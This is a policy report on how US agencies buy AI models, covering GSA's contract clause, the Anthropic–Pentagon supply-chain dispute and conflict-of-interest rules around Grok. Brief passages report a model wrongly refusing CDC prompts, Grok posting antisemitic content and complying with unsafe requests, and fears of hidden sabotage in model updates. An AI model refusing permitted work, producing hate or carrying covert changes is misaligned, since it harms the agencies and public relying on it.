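The government can run its own automated tests on the service "as deployed and configured" for its users. These tests cover the model and the agency's documents and prompts, which are likely to cause many of a benefits chatbot's mistakes. FEMA lacked such a right when it bought its planning tool through the Schedule. In the March draft, GSA classed the government's test questions as government data, which vendors may not use for training. This would not protect questions an agency used while still comparing bidders.

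The accuracy duty is weaker. A vendor must use reasonable efforts to make the model prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", but GSA sets no minimum score, so GPT-5's low honesty score in Amsterdam's tests would not by itself put a vendor in breach. To exclude models that often give confident wrong answers, the benefits agency has to write its own limit into the solicitation.

Suspension lets the agency quickly protect the public. In the earlier versions, the government could suspend use until the vendor had addressed "performance issues"; now it can do so at any time. An official could stop a chatbot that was giving dangerous advice without first proving a breach, but could also suspend a model because of a political complaint. If the agency pays by the token with no minimum spend, it can already stop paying by stopping use. Giving claimants something else to use is harder,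 which is a reason to build the application so that a second model can take over, as Canada's "model-independent" AI Answers service is designed to allow.

The cap on termination costs gives agencies little protection when they buy at promotional prices. If an agency terminates an order for cause, the vendor owes at most 25% of the order's value towards removing the system. That is $25,000 on a $100,000 order for the chatbot, but only about 12 cents on Google's $0.47 offer. An agency that accepts a nearly free model will therefore pay almost all the cost of removing it, even when the vendor is at fault.

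Record-keeping terms also matter to the choice of model. According to Zava, who writes about managing AI in business, vendors must provide a summary of the steps a system took, the sources it retrieved and its "model routing decisions", if the system records them. Some products send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to a stronger model, so the agency could use these records to find out which model gave a claimant a misleading answer. GSA warns that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

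When the contract ends, the vendor must also delete government data and custom work, including the weights of any model it has fine-tuned (trained further) for the agency, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. Before the contract ended, the benefits agency would need to arrange what happens to any model it had paid to have fine-tuned.

### Fully open and open-weight models

GSA now distinguishes between two kinds of model that people often call "open". A model is fully open if the public can inspect its architecture, weights, code, and the data used to train, validate and test it. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights without the corresponding training code and data, as Meta does with Llama. Switzerland's Apertus has public training data and could count as fully open if it meets the other conditions.

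Contractors don't have to pass GSA's requirements on origin and foreign control down to fully open models or open-source components, but they do for open-weight models. This distinction should make little difference to Llama, which has an American developer, but it could discourage contractors from offering a foreign open-weight model that performs well.

GSA's distinction makes some sense, because outsiders who can examine the training data have a better chance of finding deliberate manipulation than those who have only the weights, although few people could check a dataset of that size. But the distinction seems misplaced for another risk GSA asked about in June, that foreign owners might covertly change a model after an agency had bought it. A developer can't change a copy that already runs on an American company's computers, whether or not it published the training data.

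The exception will probably help few agencies, because most of the strongest downloadable models don't come with their training data. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had objected to the June text, and Will lists the possible exclusion of open-source AI among the industry's main concerns. ACT (2026), an association of app developers, asked GSA to leave out open-source and open-weight developers that don't host a service. PSC urged GSA to fix the "unworkable" duties that contractors would have had to pass down to open-weight developers. Such a developer may have no contract with the company that sells its model to an agency, because anyone can download the model.

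GSA may have partly met this objection in another way. It now defines a subcontractor as a supplier that handles government data, and a developer that only publishes weights handles none. The contractor might then have no subcontractor to pass the foreign-control requirements to, but still have no exception from them. GSA should settle this in the formal rule, because cautious contractors will otherwise avoid open-weight models.

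### Who objected, and what GSA changed

Civil-society groups worried most about politics. In a joint letter on the June text, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn raised concerns about the Unbiased AI Principles. In October, GSA removed the list of principles and the ban on building in "partisan or ideological judgments". Vendors must still supply documents about the principles on request, and agencies can still test for "unsolicited ideological content".

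Will reports in *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) that this did not fully satisfy the groups. EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and fears that officials could use the phrase to reject vendors over content they dislike. CDT's Quinn Anex-Ries thinks the accuracy duty leaves an official some room to "force the hand of a vendor", though much less than before. McSherry's concern is more serious because the government can now suspend a model without proving any performance failure.

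Jessica Tillipman welcomed the removal with the "Hallelujah" in the headline. She thinks the principles are unworkable, both technically and in a contract, but accepts that GSA's options are limited while the executive order is in force. She had more direct success on data. At GSA's listening session in July, she proposed asking whether information is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether many records together could reveal this even if no single record does. GSA adopted a very similar definition of "government usage context".

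A developer might keep no claimant's name but still notice that questions about eviction had doubled in one state, or that a benefits office was testing a new fraud check. GSA now treats records that support such conclusions as sensitive. Tillipman sees a tension between protecting this information and letting vendors collect what they need to keep their products working well.

Industry wanted narrower duties and more protection for its own property. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, objected that the government would own outputs containing a vendor's existing material. It also pointed out that GSA protected material from before the contract but not material a vendor developed independently afterwards. GSA changed both provisions. It also granted the association's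 request to exempt contractors' internal AI tools, but rejected its proposal to exempt business software with built-in AI.

Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely adopted this approach for subcontractors. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule, and the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, still thinks parts of the October clause could keep companies out of the market.

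### Which contracts the clause binds

The deviation binds GSA's own contracting officers. According to *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), they must use the new text in solicitations issued on or after the effective date. They may add it to existing contracts, but must give the vendor something of value in return. The text remains in effect until GSA rescinds it or makes it part of its permanent regulations.

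The clause reaches other agencies mainly through GSA's government-wide contracts. Alston & Bird list the Schedule among the contracts GSA had in mind, and GSA planned to add the clause to it in an update set for 6 November 2026. GSA normally asks existing vendors to accept a modification when it updates the Schedule, so the Household Benefits Administration should check that a vendor's contract contains the clause before placing an order. If the agency buys a model through its own contract, GSA's deviation doesn't require the clause, but the agency could copy the terms.

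In its June Federal Register notice, GSA left open whether it would use a "deviation and/or formal rulemaking". It started with a deviation, and by late November the formal rulemaking, which will include another public comment period, was still to come. GSA will then have to decide how to treat open-weight models, whether to define "unsolicited ideological content", and whether to require a reason for suspending a model. It could also change any of the terms vendors have just accepted.

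### Can a small reseller enforce the terms?

Many agencies buy a developer's model through a reseller or integrator, which signs the contract and is responsible for complying with the clause. In June, GSA proposed that contractors pass its terms through the whole supply chain. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) notes that the companies receiving those terms may not be party to the main contract. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* adds that some providers may not know they are supporting federal work.

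Contractors would have had 30 days to certify whether a model had been configured to comply with foreign rules. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement said that developers typically don't share this information with customers, and asked for a safe harbour so that a contractor would not be liable when a developer refused to cooperate.

GSA eased the burden on contractors in October. They must now make "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors, and they have to pass on the terms only to those that handle government data. The main contractor is still responsible for carrying out the clause and must report a material violation within 72 hours, which could be difficult if the developer doesn't tell it about one.

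A test based on who handles the agency's data can also miss the company that controls the model. If an integrator runs Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon handles the data and Anthropic may not. The terms might then bind Amazon but not Anthropic, which decides when to retire the model.

GSA accepts this limit for retirements. When another company controls the retirement, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days of hearing about it and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November and recommended Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. A reseller that heard that day and took the full five business days to pass on the notice would have left the agency 54 days to test the new model and switch. That is enough time for an agency that already has its test questions, but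 the reseller couldn't have kept the old model running past 30 November.

A small reseller can promise to pass on notices, but it has little power to make a large developer delay a change, explain one or open its systems for testing. The agency can penalise the reseller, but that may not change the developer's behaviour. For a public chatbot, the Household Benefits Administration would do better to contract directly with the developer, or to require bidders to submit the developer's signed agreement to the notice and testing terms with their offers.

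## Can the government shut out a vendor after a dispute?

A federal agency can stop buying from a vendor whose terms it dislikes. Courts disagree about how much further the government can go. The cases arose from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the right to use a model for any lawful purpose, the kind of licence that GSA put in its March draft. By early December 2026 civilian agencies could buy Claude again, but the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, still excluded it.

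### The two uses Anthropic refused to allow

Much of what is public about the dispute comes from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in northern California. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave commercial customers but prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model.

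In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for the weapons and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from other agencies too, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its limits on use. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

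Up to this point it was a fairly ordinary contract dispute. A department that answers to Congress and the courts has good reason not to let a supplier decide which lawful tasks its software may perform, and a supplier has good reason not to sell a product for work it thinks the product will do badly. If they can't agree, the department usually buys from someone else.

### The ban reaches civilian agencies

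On 27 February, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Defense. About an hour later, Hegseth told his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also barred anyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

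According to Lin's interim ruling, quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, these measures would have barred the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website, and barred a company with a Claude-powered customer service chatbot from being a defense contractor. The government had never before applied the supply-chain label to a domestic company.

Civilian agencies reacted within hours. GSA suspended Claude on USAi, and OPM blocked its employees' access. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorize a Claude model, and VA suspended access on 3 March. HHS announced that it would disable Claude, and only afterward told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

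The FDA began moving its Elsa assistant from Claude to Gemini after the ban. Lin's order describes an Anthropic partner, whose contract with the company was worth millions of dollars a year, switching to a competing model for its FDA work. This was probably part of the same change, though the order names neither Elsa nor the new model.

The documented harm was mainly to companies. Trade associations told the court about "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray", and said members had to re-engineer products containing Claude. Anthropic predicted that the full designation would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026. These accounts come from organizations that wanted the measures overturned, though the government offered no evidence against Anthropic's forecast. Agencies don't appear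 to have published what they spent on rewriting prompts, retesting tools or retraining staff.

The harm to the public would depend on whether an agency had a replacement ready. Suppose the Household Benefits Administration ran its chatbot on Claude alone and switched it off from 27 February until the court intervened on 26 March. If the chatbot normally handled five million questions a year, about 370,000 questions would have gone to the telephone helpline or gone unanswered.

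### Interim orders and a partial return

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. A company that challenges an exclusion under the newer statute must petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The other case went to Judge Lin in California.

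On 26 March, Lin blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the designation before her while the case continued. Her order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and expressly left it free to switch to other suppliers by lawful means. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, so contractors still could not use Claude on defense contracts. According to the trade outlet MeriTalk, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a conflict.

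Civilian agencies gradually returned to Anthropic's Claude. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reported that the Federal Communications Commission had ordered Claude through a reseller in May and July. The Energy Department's top IT official told FedScoop that "everybody wants" it. By October, GSA had agreed on a new discount with Anthropic, and HHS planned to keep using Claude.

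The administration still had no single position on Anthropic. On 2 September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the company and the government as "in tune together". The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, posted that Anthropic was "still a designated supply chain risk". Jessica Tillipman told FedScoop that the government's stance was contradictory.

### Choosing another vendor and punishing one

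Lin accepted that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". An agency can put a term in its solicitation and reject bidders who won't accept it. It can also let a contract expire, or end it early under the government's standard right to terminate for convenience. A developer that loses a contract in any of these ways can still compete for the next one.

Agencies usually exclude a vendor from future work through debarment, which requires notice and a chance to respond and normally lasts no more than three years. Federal rules allow agencies to debar a vendor to protect the government, but not to punish the vendor. The president banned Anthropic without a hearing or an end date, and Hegseth's boycott also restricted what private companies could buy for their own use.

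An agency's freedom is limited even when it acts as a customer. If it ends a contract because the contractor criticised it, a court may weigh the contractor's right to speak against the agency's interest in working efficiently. Lin ruled that the measures against Anthropic went well beyond a customer's decision, so this more lenient test did not apply. She added that the government would have failed it anyway.

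The civilian agencies argued that choosing among optional models was only "internal IT housekeeping". Lin rejected this defence for Treasury, State, GSA, OPM and four other civilian bodies because they had ended their use of Claude on the president's instructions. On the same claim, she ruled for HHS, VA and three others because the record did not show that they had made a final decision. Pausing a model is therefore legally safer than announcing a permanent break, but it isn't a complete defence, since HHS and VA still lost on free speech and due process.

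Lin also rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling therefore leaves open whether a president could order agencies to stop using a product for a reason unrelated to speech.

### Two laws for excluding a supplier

Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief that the two statutes define a supply-chain risk differently, though both allow the government to exclude a supplier without the usual debarment process.

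| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense legislation of 2010–11 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can use it | Defense Department leaders | The head of any executive agency |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology in federal procurement more broadly |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | Any person |
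| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Steps before exclusion | Consult officials; find in writing that exclusion is necessary and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available; notify Congress | Similar findings, plus notice to the vendor and time to respond, which the agency can delay in an urgent case |
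| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Exclusion lawful, 25 September |

### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

Lin first found direct evidence that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the measures. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in a four-page memorandum, the only analysis supporting the designation. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly, and Lin found that it had not proved this.

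She also doubted that officials feared sabotage. Three days before the ban, Hegseth had raised the possibility of forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, which would treat the company as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here." The government later discussed using a newer Anthropic model, Mythos, for sensitive work.

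Lin ruled that due process entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond, because the designation damaged its reputation and took away its right to be considered for federal work. A hearing might also have helped the Pentagon check Michael's warning, made in his memorandum, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The undisputed evidence was that the company could not access a model once the department had deployed it.

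Lin read section 3252 as covering covert sabotage, not open disagreement over contract terms. The Pentagon had also failed to explain why less intrusive measures wouldn't work. Its own rules required a risk assessment from the undersecretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that industry had overwhelmingly supported Anthropic and welcomed the decision.

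### Why the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion under section 4713. CCIA, a technology industry association that supported Anthropic in court, sets out the reasoning in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

The majority gave "manipulate" a neutral dictionary meaning, roughly to arrange, operate or control something skilfully, and read "deny" as declining to allow a function. Neither word required bad intent, so the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". A vendor could therefore pose a supply-chain risk even by openly restricting how its product works. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the conclusion that the department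 had "ample support" for finding such a risk in Claude.

There is a practical argument for this reading. If an essential tool refuses to work, the user has the same problem whether the vendor acted from malice or principle, and malice is hard to prove in advance. Buying from someone else also doesn't remove the tool from products that contractors supply, while an exclusion can. (Lin noted that the Pentagon's memorandum had not raised the subcontractor problem and that ordinary procurement rules seemed able to deal with it.)

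In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read the same words alongside the law's history and concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that, under the majority's approach, a contractor becomes a risk if it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the department considers unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words supported the opposite reading.

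Henderson's concern extends beyond the Pentagon because any agency head can use section 4713. OMB requires every LLM vendor to give agencies its acceptable use policy, so most vendors that sell to the government have restrictions of some kind. On the majority's reading, a health secretary who found a developer's restrictions unreasonable could try to exclude the developer from the department's systems. The secretary would still have to show that exclusion was necessary and that no less intrusive measure would work, but a court might defer to that judgment.

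The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, because "adversary" and "subvert" suggest hostility more strongly than "any person" and "manipulate". Their views of the Constitution are much harder to reconcile. Lin found retaliation for speech, while the majority found that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 act or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The title of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) indicates that the appeals ruling rested on the terms Anthropic refused rather than what it said. The majority also deferred more to the Pentagon on national security and reviewed only the department's exclusion of Claude, while Lin also had to judge a government-wide ban and a boycott that the government's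 lawyers conceded had no statutory basis.

### Is a vendor's control over its model a security risk?

During the California case, the government stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running model. It argued instead that a future update might contain hidden changes that tests would miss. It conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, but officials argued that Anthropic was different because they no longer trusted it.

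A buyer can reasonably consider whether it trusts a vendor, since no test can cover everything a model might do. A company that strongly opposes certain uses might build its next model to resist them. But Anthropic had stated its limits openly and offered to help the Pentagon stop using its products, which is weak evidence that it would secretly sabotage them. The department also decided when to install each new version and tested it first. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) paraphrases Anthropic's lawyer as telling the appeals court that the department could "just not buy it" if it still didn't trust the company.

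Civilian agencies may depend more on the developer than the Pentagon did. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene during use, and the government version does not. In 2025 the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A benefits office could have similar trouble if a filter wrongly blocked a claimant's question about domestic violence. Excluding one company would not prevent this, because other developers' filters can make the same error. The agency needs to test for refusals and have a contact at the developer who can correct them quickly.

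OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. Hegseth's January policy required "any lawful use" in every AI contract, so OpenAI presumably accepted that term. The two sides also reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his employees. Amodei was not a neutral judge of a rival's deal, and Lin's order doesn't explain how the layer works.

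If OpenAI operates that layer itself, it may have more practical power to block a request than Anthropic had, because Anthropic's limits existed only in a contract. That would make it harder to explain by technical control alone why the government treated the two companies differently. The government could answer that OpenAI had accepted the government's authority to decide which lawful uses to allow. But then the dispute would be about contract terms, and an agency can normally settle that kind of dispute by choosing another vendor.

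### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the decision. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the decision gives the defense secretary and others "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

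The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are little evidence, but the split decision and the conflict with Lin's ruling also make a rehearing more plausible.

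Until the court decides, the exclusion could affect civilian services through the companies that build them. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the Justice Department told Lin the section 3252 designation would not stop defense contractors from using Claude for other federal work. But according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. An integrator that serves both the Pentagon and the Household Benefits Administration may decide that maintaining two versions of its chatbot costs too much. The benefits agency could then receive no offers that use Claude, even though it can legally buy the model.

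## Who polices ties between vendors and officials?

Politics can help a vendor as well as hurt one. Federal law limits how companies and officials may use money, jobs and inside information to influence a purchase. But many of these limits apply only to competitions or large contracts, and agencies got much of their AI through offers of a dollar or less.

### Six safeguards and their gaps

| Safeguard | What it forbids or requires | Whom it covers | Who enforces it |
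|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal conflict-of-interest statute (18 U.S.C. § 208) | Working on a matter that affects one's own financial interests | Executive branch officials, but not the president or vice-president | Ethics officers, inspectors general, Justice Department |
| Procurement Integrity Act | Leaking or obtaining bids and evaluation details before an award; taking some jobs with contractors | Officials, their advisers and bidders | Contracting agencies, Justice Department |
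| Limits on later employment (18 U.S.C. § 207) | Lobbying the government for someone else on certain matters | Former officials | Justice Department |
| Organizational conflict-of-interest rules | Advising on or judging a purchase in which the company has a stake | Contractors | Contracting officers, with review by GAO and the courts |
| Contractor contribution ban (52 U.S.C. § 30119) | Giving to federal candidates, parties or political committees | Anyone negotiating or performing a federal contract | Federal Election Commission (FEC), Justice Department |
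| Lobbying Disclosure Act | Registering and reporting quarterly on issues and spending | Lobbying firms and companies with their own lobbyists | Officers of Congress, US attorney in Washington |

An ethics agreement for the US chief technology officer, published by the Office of Government Ethics, sets out the section 208 test. The official may not take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their finances, unless they have a written waiver or qualify for an exemption. The interests of the official's spouse and of any organisation the official serves as a director also count.

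Suppose a member of the Household Benefits Administration's evaluation panel owns $40,000 of shares in Google's parent company, and one bidder offers Gemini. She must sell the shares, leave the panel or get a waiver. If her shares were worth only $10,000, an exemption for small holdings in listed companies would let her stay.

She would break the Procurement Integrity Act if she told another bidder Google's price. But the act defines a procurement as a purchase made through competitive procedures, so it offers little protection in a sole-source award. An official working on a purchase above $350,000 must report any contact with a bidder about a job, and must then reject the job or step aside. Officials with leading roles in a contract above $10 million can't accept pay from the contractor for a year. The benefits chatbot, which costs about $100,000 a year, and a $1 order for an entire department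 both fall well below these thresholds.

Allegations under the act are also hard to prove. When Highlight Technologies lost a GSA order for data analytics support, it accused the winner of violating the act, among other complaints, but GAO denied the protest.

Section 207 permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific contract they worked on. For two years, they also can't represent a company on contracts that were under their responsibility in their last year in government. Senior officials can't lobby their old agency for a year. These rules don't stop a former official from working for an AI developer and advising colleagues on how to win the next contract.

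The rules on organizational conflicts of interest cover a company's own conflicts. A consultant that sells Gemini shouldn't score the bids for a chatbot, and a company that writes the requirements shouldn't then compete to meet them. HHS's draft plan for pilots raised this problem because vendors would recommend what the department should buy next. Congress ordered stronger rules in 2022, and regulators proposed them in January 2025. Those rules weren't final when the government began overhauling the FAR three months later. The rewritten FAR appears to keep the basic duty to avoid or reduce these conflicts. An agency can also write its own restriction into the solicitation so that it doesn't have to rely on that duty.

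The contribution ban applies to a company from the start of negotiations until it completes the contract, but FEC rules expressly allow its officers, employees and shareholders to give their own money. The company can also run a political action committee funded by its employees' voluntary donations. The company itself may not give to a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums. The FEC's $34,000 fine against Suffolk Construction in 2017, for $200,000 in such gifts, was a weak deterrent.

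Buying through resellers creates another gap, because the ban applies to companies that contract directly with the federal government. A developer that sells only through Carahsoft, the reseller behind many of the OneGov offers, may not count as a contractor. Donations to inaugural funds are also outside the ban because they don't pay for an election campaign.

Lobbying disclosure misses some of the most important conversations between vendors and officials. A person generally counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact for a client and, over three months, spend at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying. A chief executive who has dinner with the president probably doesn't meet that test. The law covers contacts with senior and political officials but not most career staff, so a sales pitch to an ordinary contracting officer isn't lobbying. Disclosure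 reports name the agencies a company contacted but not the individual officials.

### How Grok entered government

Until May 2025, Elon Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the White House's cost-cutting team, while running xAI, which makes Grok. He was a special government employee, a temporary status for people expected to work no more than 130 days in a year. Musk didn't have to sell his businesses but was supposed to follow conflict-of-interest laws and step aside when necessary (Michigan Public, 2025). Section 208 applies to special government employees, but some other ethics rules are looser for them, and many can keep their financial disclosures confidential.

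Reuters' *US senator calls for AI competition in Pentagon contracting* cites an earlier Reuters report that DOGE was expanding its use of Grok to analyse government data, potentially in violation of conflict-of-interest laws. Whether Musk broke section 208 would depend on whether he personally took part in the decision to use Grok. There is no public record of a charge against him.

According to FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*, GSA staff met xAI representatives, but not Musk, on 4 June 2025, and an xAI agreement on Carahsoft's website included the words "GSA Approved 6.26.25". Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a software update. Wired's sources said GSA dropped a planned deal with the company because of the posts.

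Grok was therefore missing when USAi opened in August. Washington Technology's *GSA introduces USAi.Gov to streamline AI adoption across government* reports that GSA had considered including xAI. GSA said that a model's absence "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination" and that the agency applied the same checks to every company. GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, planned to evaluate Grok 3 and Grok 4 together and take the results to a safety board.

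Later that month, Wired obtained emails suggesting that the White House had intervened. According to Engadget's summary of the report, *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved*, GSA's leaders demanded that staff add xAI's products to the list of approved vendors. On 25 September, GSA announced that agencies could buy Grok for 42 cents. FedScoop reports that the offer's 18-month term was the longest under OneGov at the time.

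These emails are the strongest public evidence of political influence over a choice of model for civilian agencies. They indicate the pressure came from above GSA's evaluators. They don't establish that Musk asked for help or that GSA ignored a failed test. Musk and Trump had fallen out publicly in June, which makes a simple personal favour less likely. The White House may have wanted every major American developer on the list.

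A GSA official told FedScoop that the agency's safety team had tested Grok 4 and found that it met GSA's guidelines. FedScoop's *Advocacy groups escalate fight over Grok in government after OneGov deal* reports that Public Citizen and its allies asked GSA to publish that assessment. They also wanted OMB to suspend Grok until the government had checked whether it complied with the president's order on biased AI. xAI sent FedScoop an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies," and GSA and OMB did not respond before publication.

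The dispute was also going on inside the government. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) describes a report in which a GSA team told the agency's leaders that Grok's failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that without added filters it too often complied with unsafe requests. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that Grok was still missing from USAi largely because of safety concerns, although GSA officials had been told to put xAI's logo on the site.

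GSA's Josh Gruenbaum replied that the agency had "followed established procedures" and would keep Grok on the Schedule. His answer doesn't necessarily contradict the team's report, because a vendor can join the Schedule without passing USAi's tests. A buyer who saw Grok in both places could easily have missed the difference.

Objections to Grok have come from a security agency as well as from Musk's political opponents. The Wall Street Journal reports that a classified National Security Agency review in November 2024, before Musk had a government job, found security concerns with Grok that it didn't find with other models, including Claude. Outsiders can't check that review. *Grok Bot Usage By Defense Department Queried By Senate Democrats* (Clifford, 2026) reports that six Democratic senators wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in February 2026 about Grok's antisemitic and other dangerous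 content. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) published another letter in March about the Pentagon's decision to give Grok access to classified systems. The Pentagon had already said it was "excited" to have xAI on board, and DefenseScoop reported that it added Grok and ChatGPT to its internal AI platform on 31 August.

USAi's *API Documentation* now lists three Grok models that agencies can connect to their own software. USAi applies a Microsoft filter for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence to xAI's and OpenAI's models. The filter may address part of the GSA team's concern, since the team was describing Grok without such protection. But GSA doesn't appear to have explained whether it added Grok because of the filter, a newer model or a decision by its leaders.

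### Sending the public to Grok

A government website can also promote a model without an agency visibly buying anything. In early 2026, a federal nutrition site sent visitors to the public version of Grok. An official told Government Executive (2026) that people could use any model they liked and that Grok was "an approved government tool". The White House and the departments of Health and Agriculture didn't answer questions about whether there was a contract, why they chose Grok, or what would keep its answers accurate. xAI didn't respond.

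If the government bought nothing, a competitor has no award to protest, and the contract rules on testing and notice don't apply. Ethics rules forbid officials from using their office to endorse a product, with some exceptions, but a competitor can't enforce them. Grok's approval for use by government staff is a weak reason to recommend it to the public, because the public version may have different filters.

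The White House's National Design Studio built the nutrition site and later America.gov. Scribner (2026) reports in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* that America.gov doesn't prominently identify its models. Joe Gebbia, who leads the studio, told reporters that it uses Grok and Gemini. Gebbia is also a director of Tesla, which Musk runs, and his director profile there lists his government job. Tesla agreed in January 2026 to invest $2 billion in xAI.

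Section 208 counts the interests of organisations an official serves as a director, so Gebbia's seat on Tesla's board could be a conflict if he took part in choosing Grok. Ethics officers would have to decide whether the choice affected Tesla's investment directly and predictably, which is far from certain given xAI's size. Public reports show an apparent conflict, but they don't establish who chose the models, whether Gebbia stepped aside or whether he had a waiver, so they don't show a violation. The White House could resolve most of these questions by publishing its reasons for choosing Grok and any ethics advice Gebbia received.

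### Waivers for a White House adviser

The official who appoints someone can waive section 208 for that person by finding in writing that their financial interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of their work. The White House granted waivers to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency as a special government employee.

Sacks sold some holdings, including Amazon, Meta and xAI. But Michigan Public (2025) reports that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 investments in technology companies connected to AI. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the waivers a "sham" because they lacked rigorous, objective analysis. Defenders of waivers usually argue that government needs people who understand an industry, and that those people often have money in it. This is a good argument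 for hiring an investor, but it does less to justify letting him keep hundreds of related investments.

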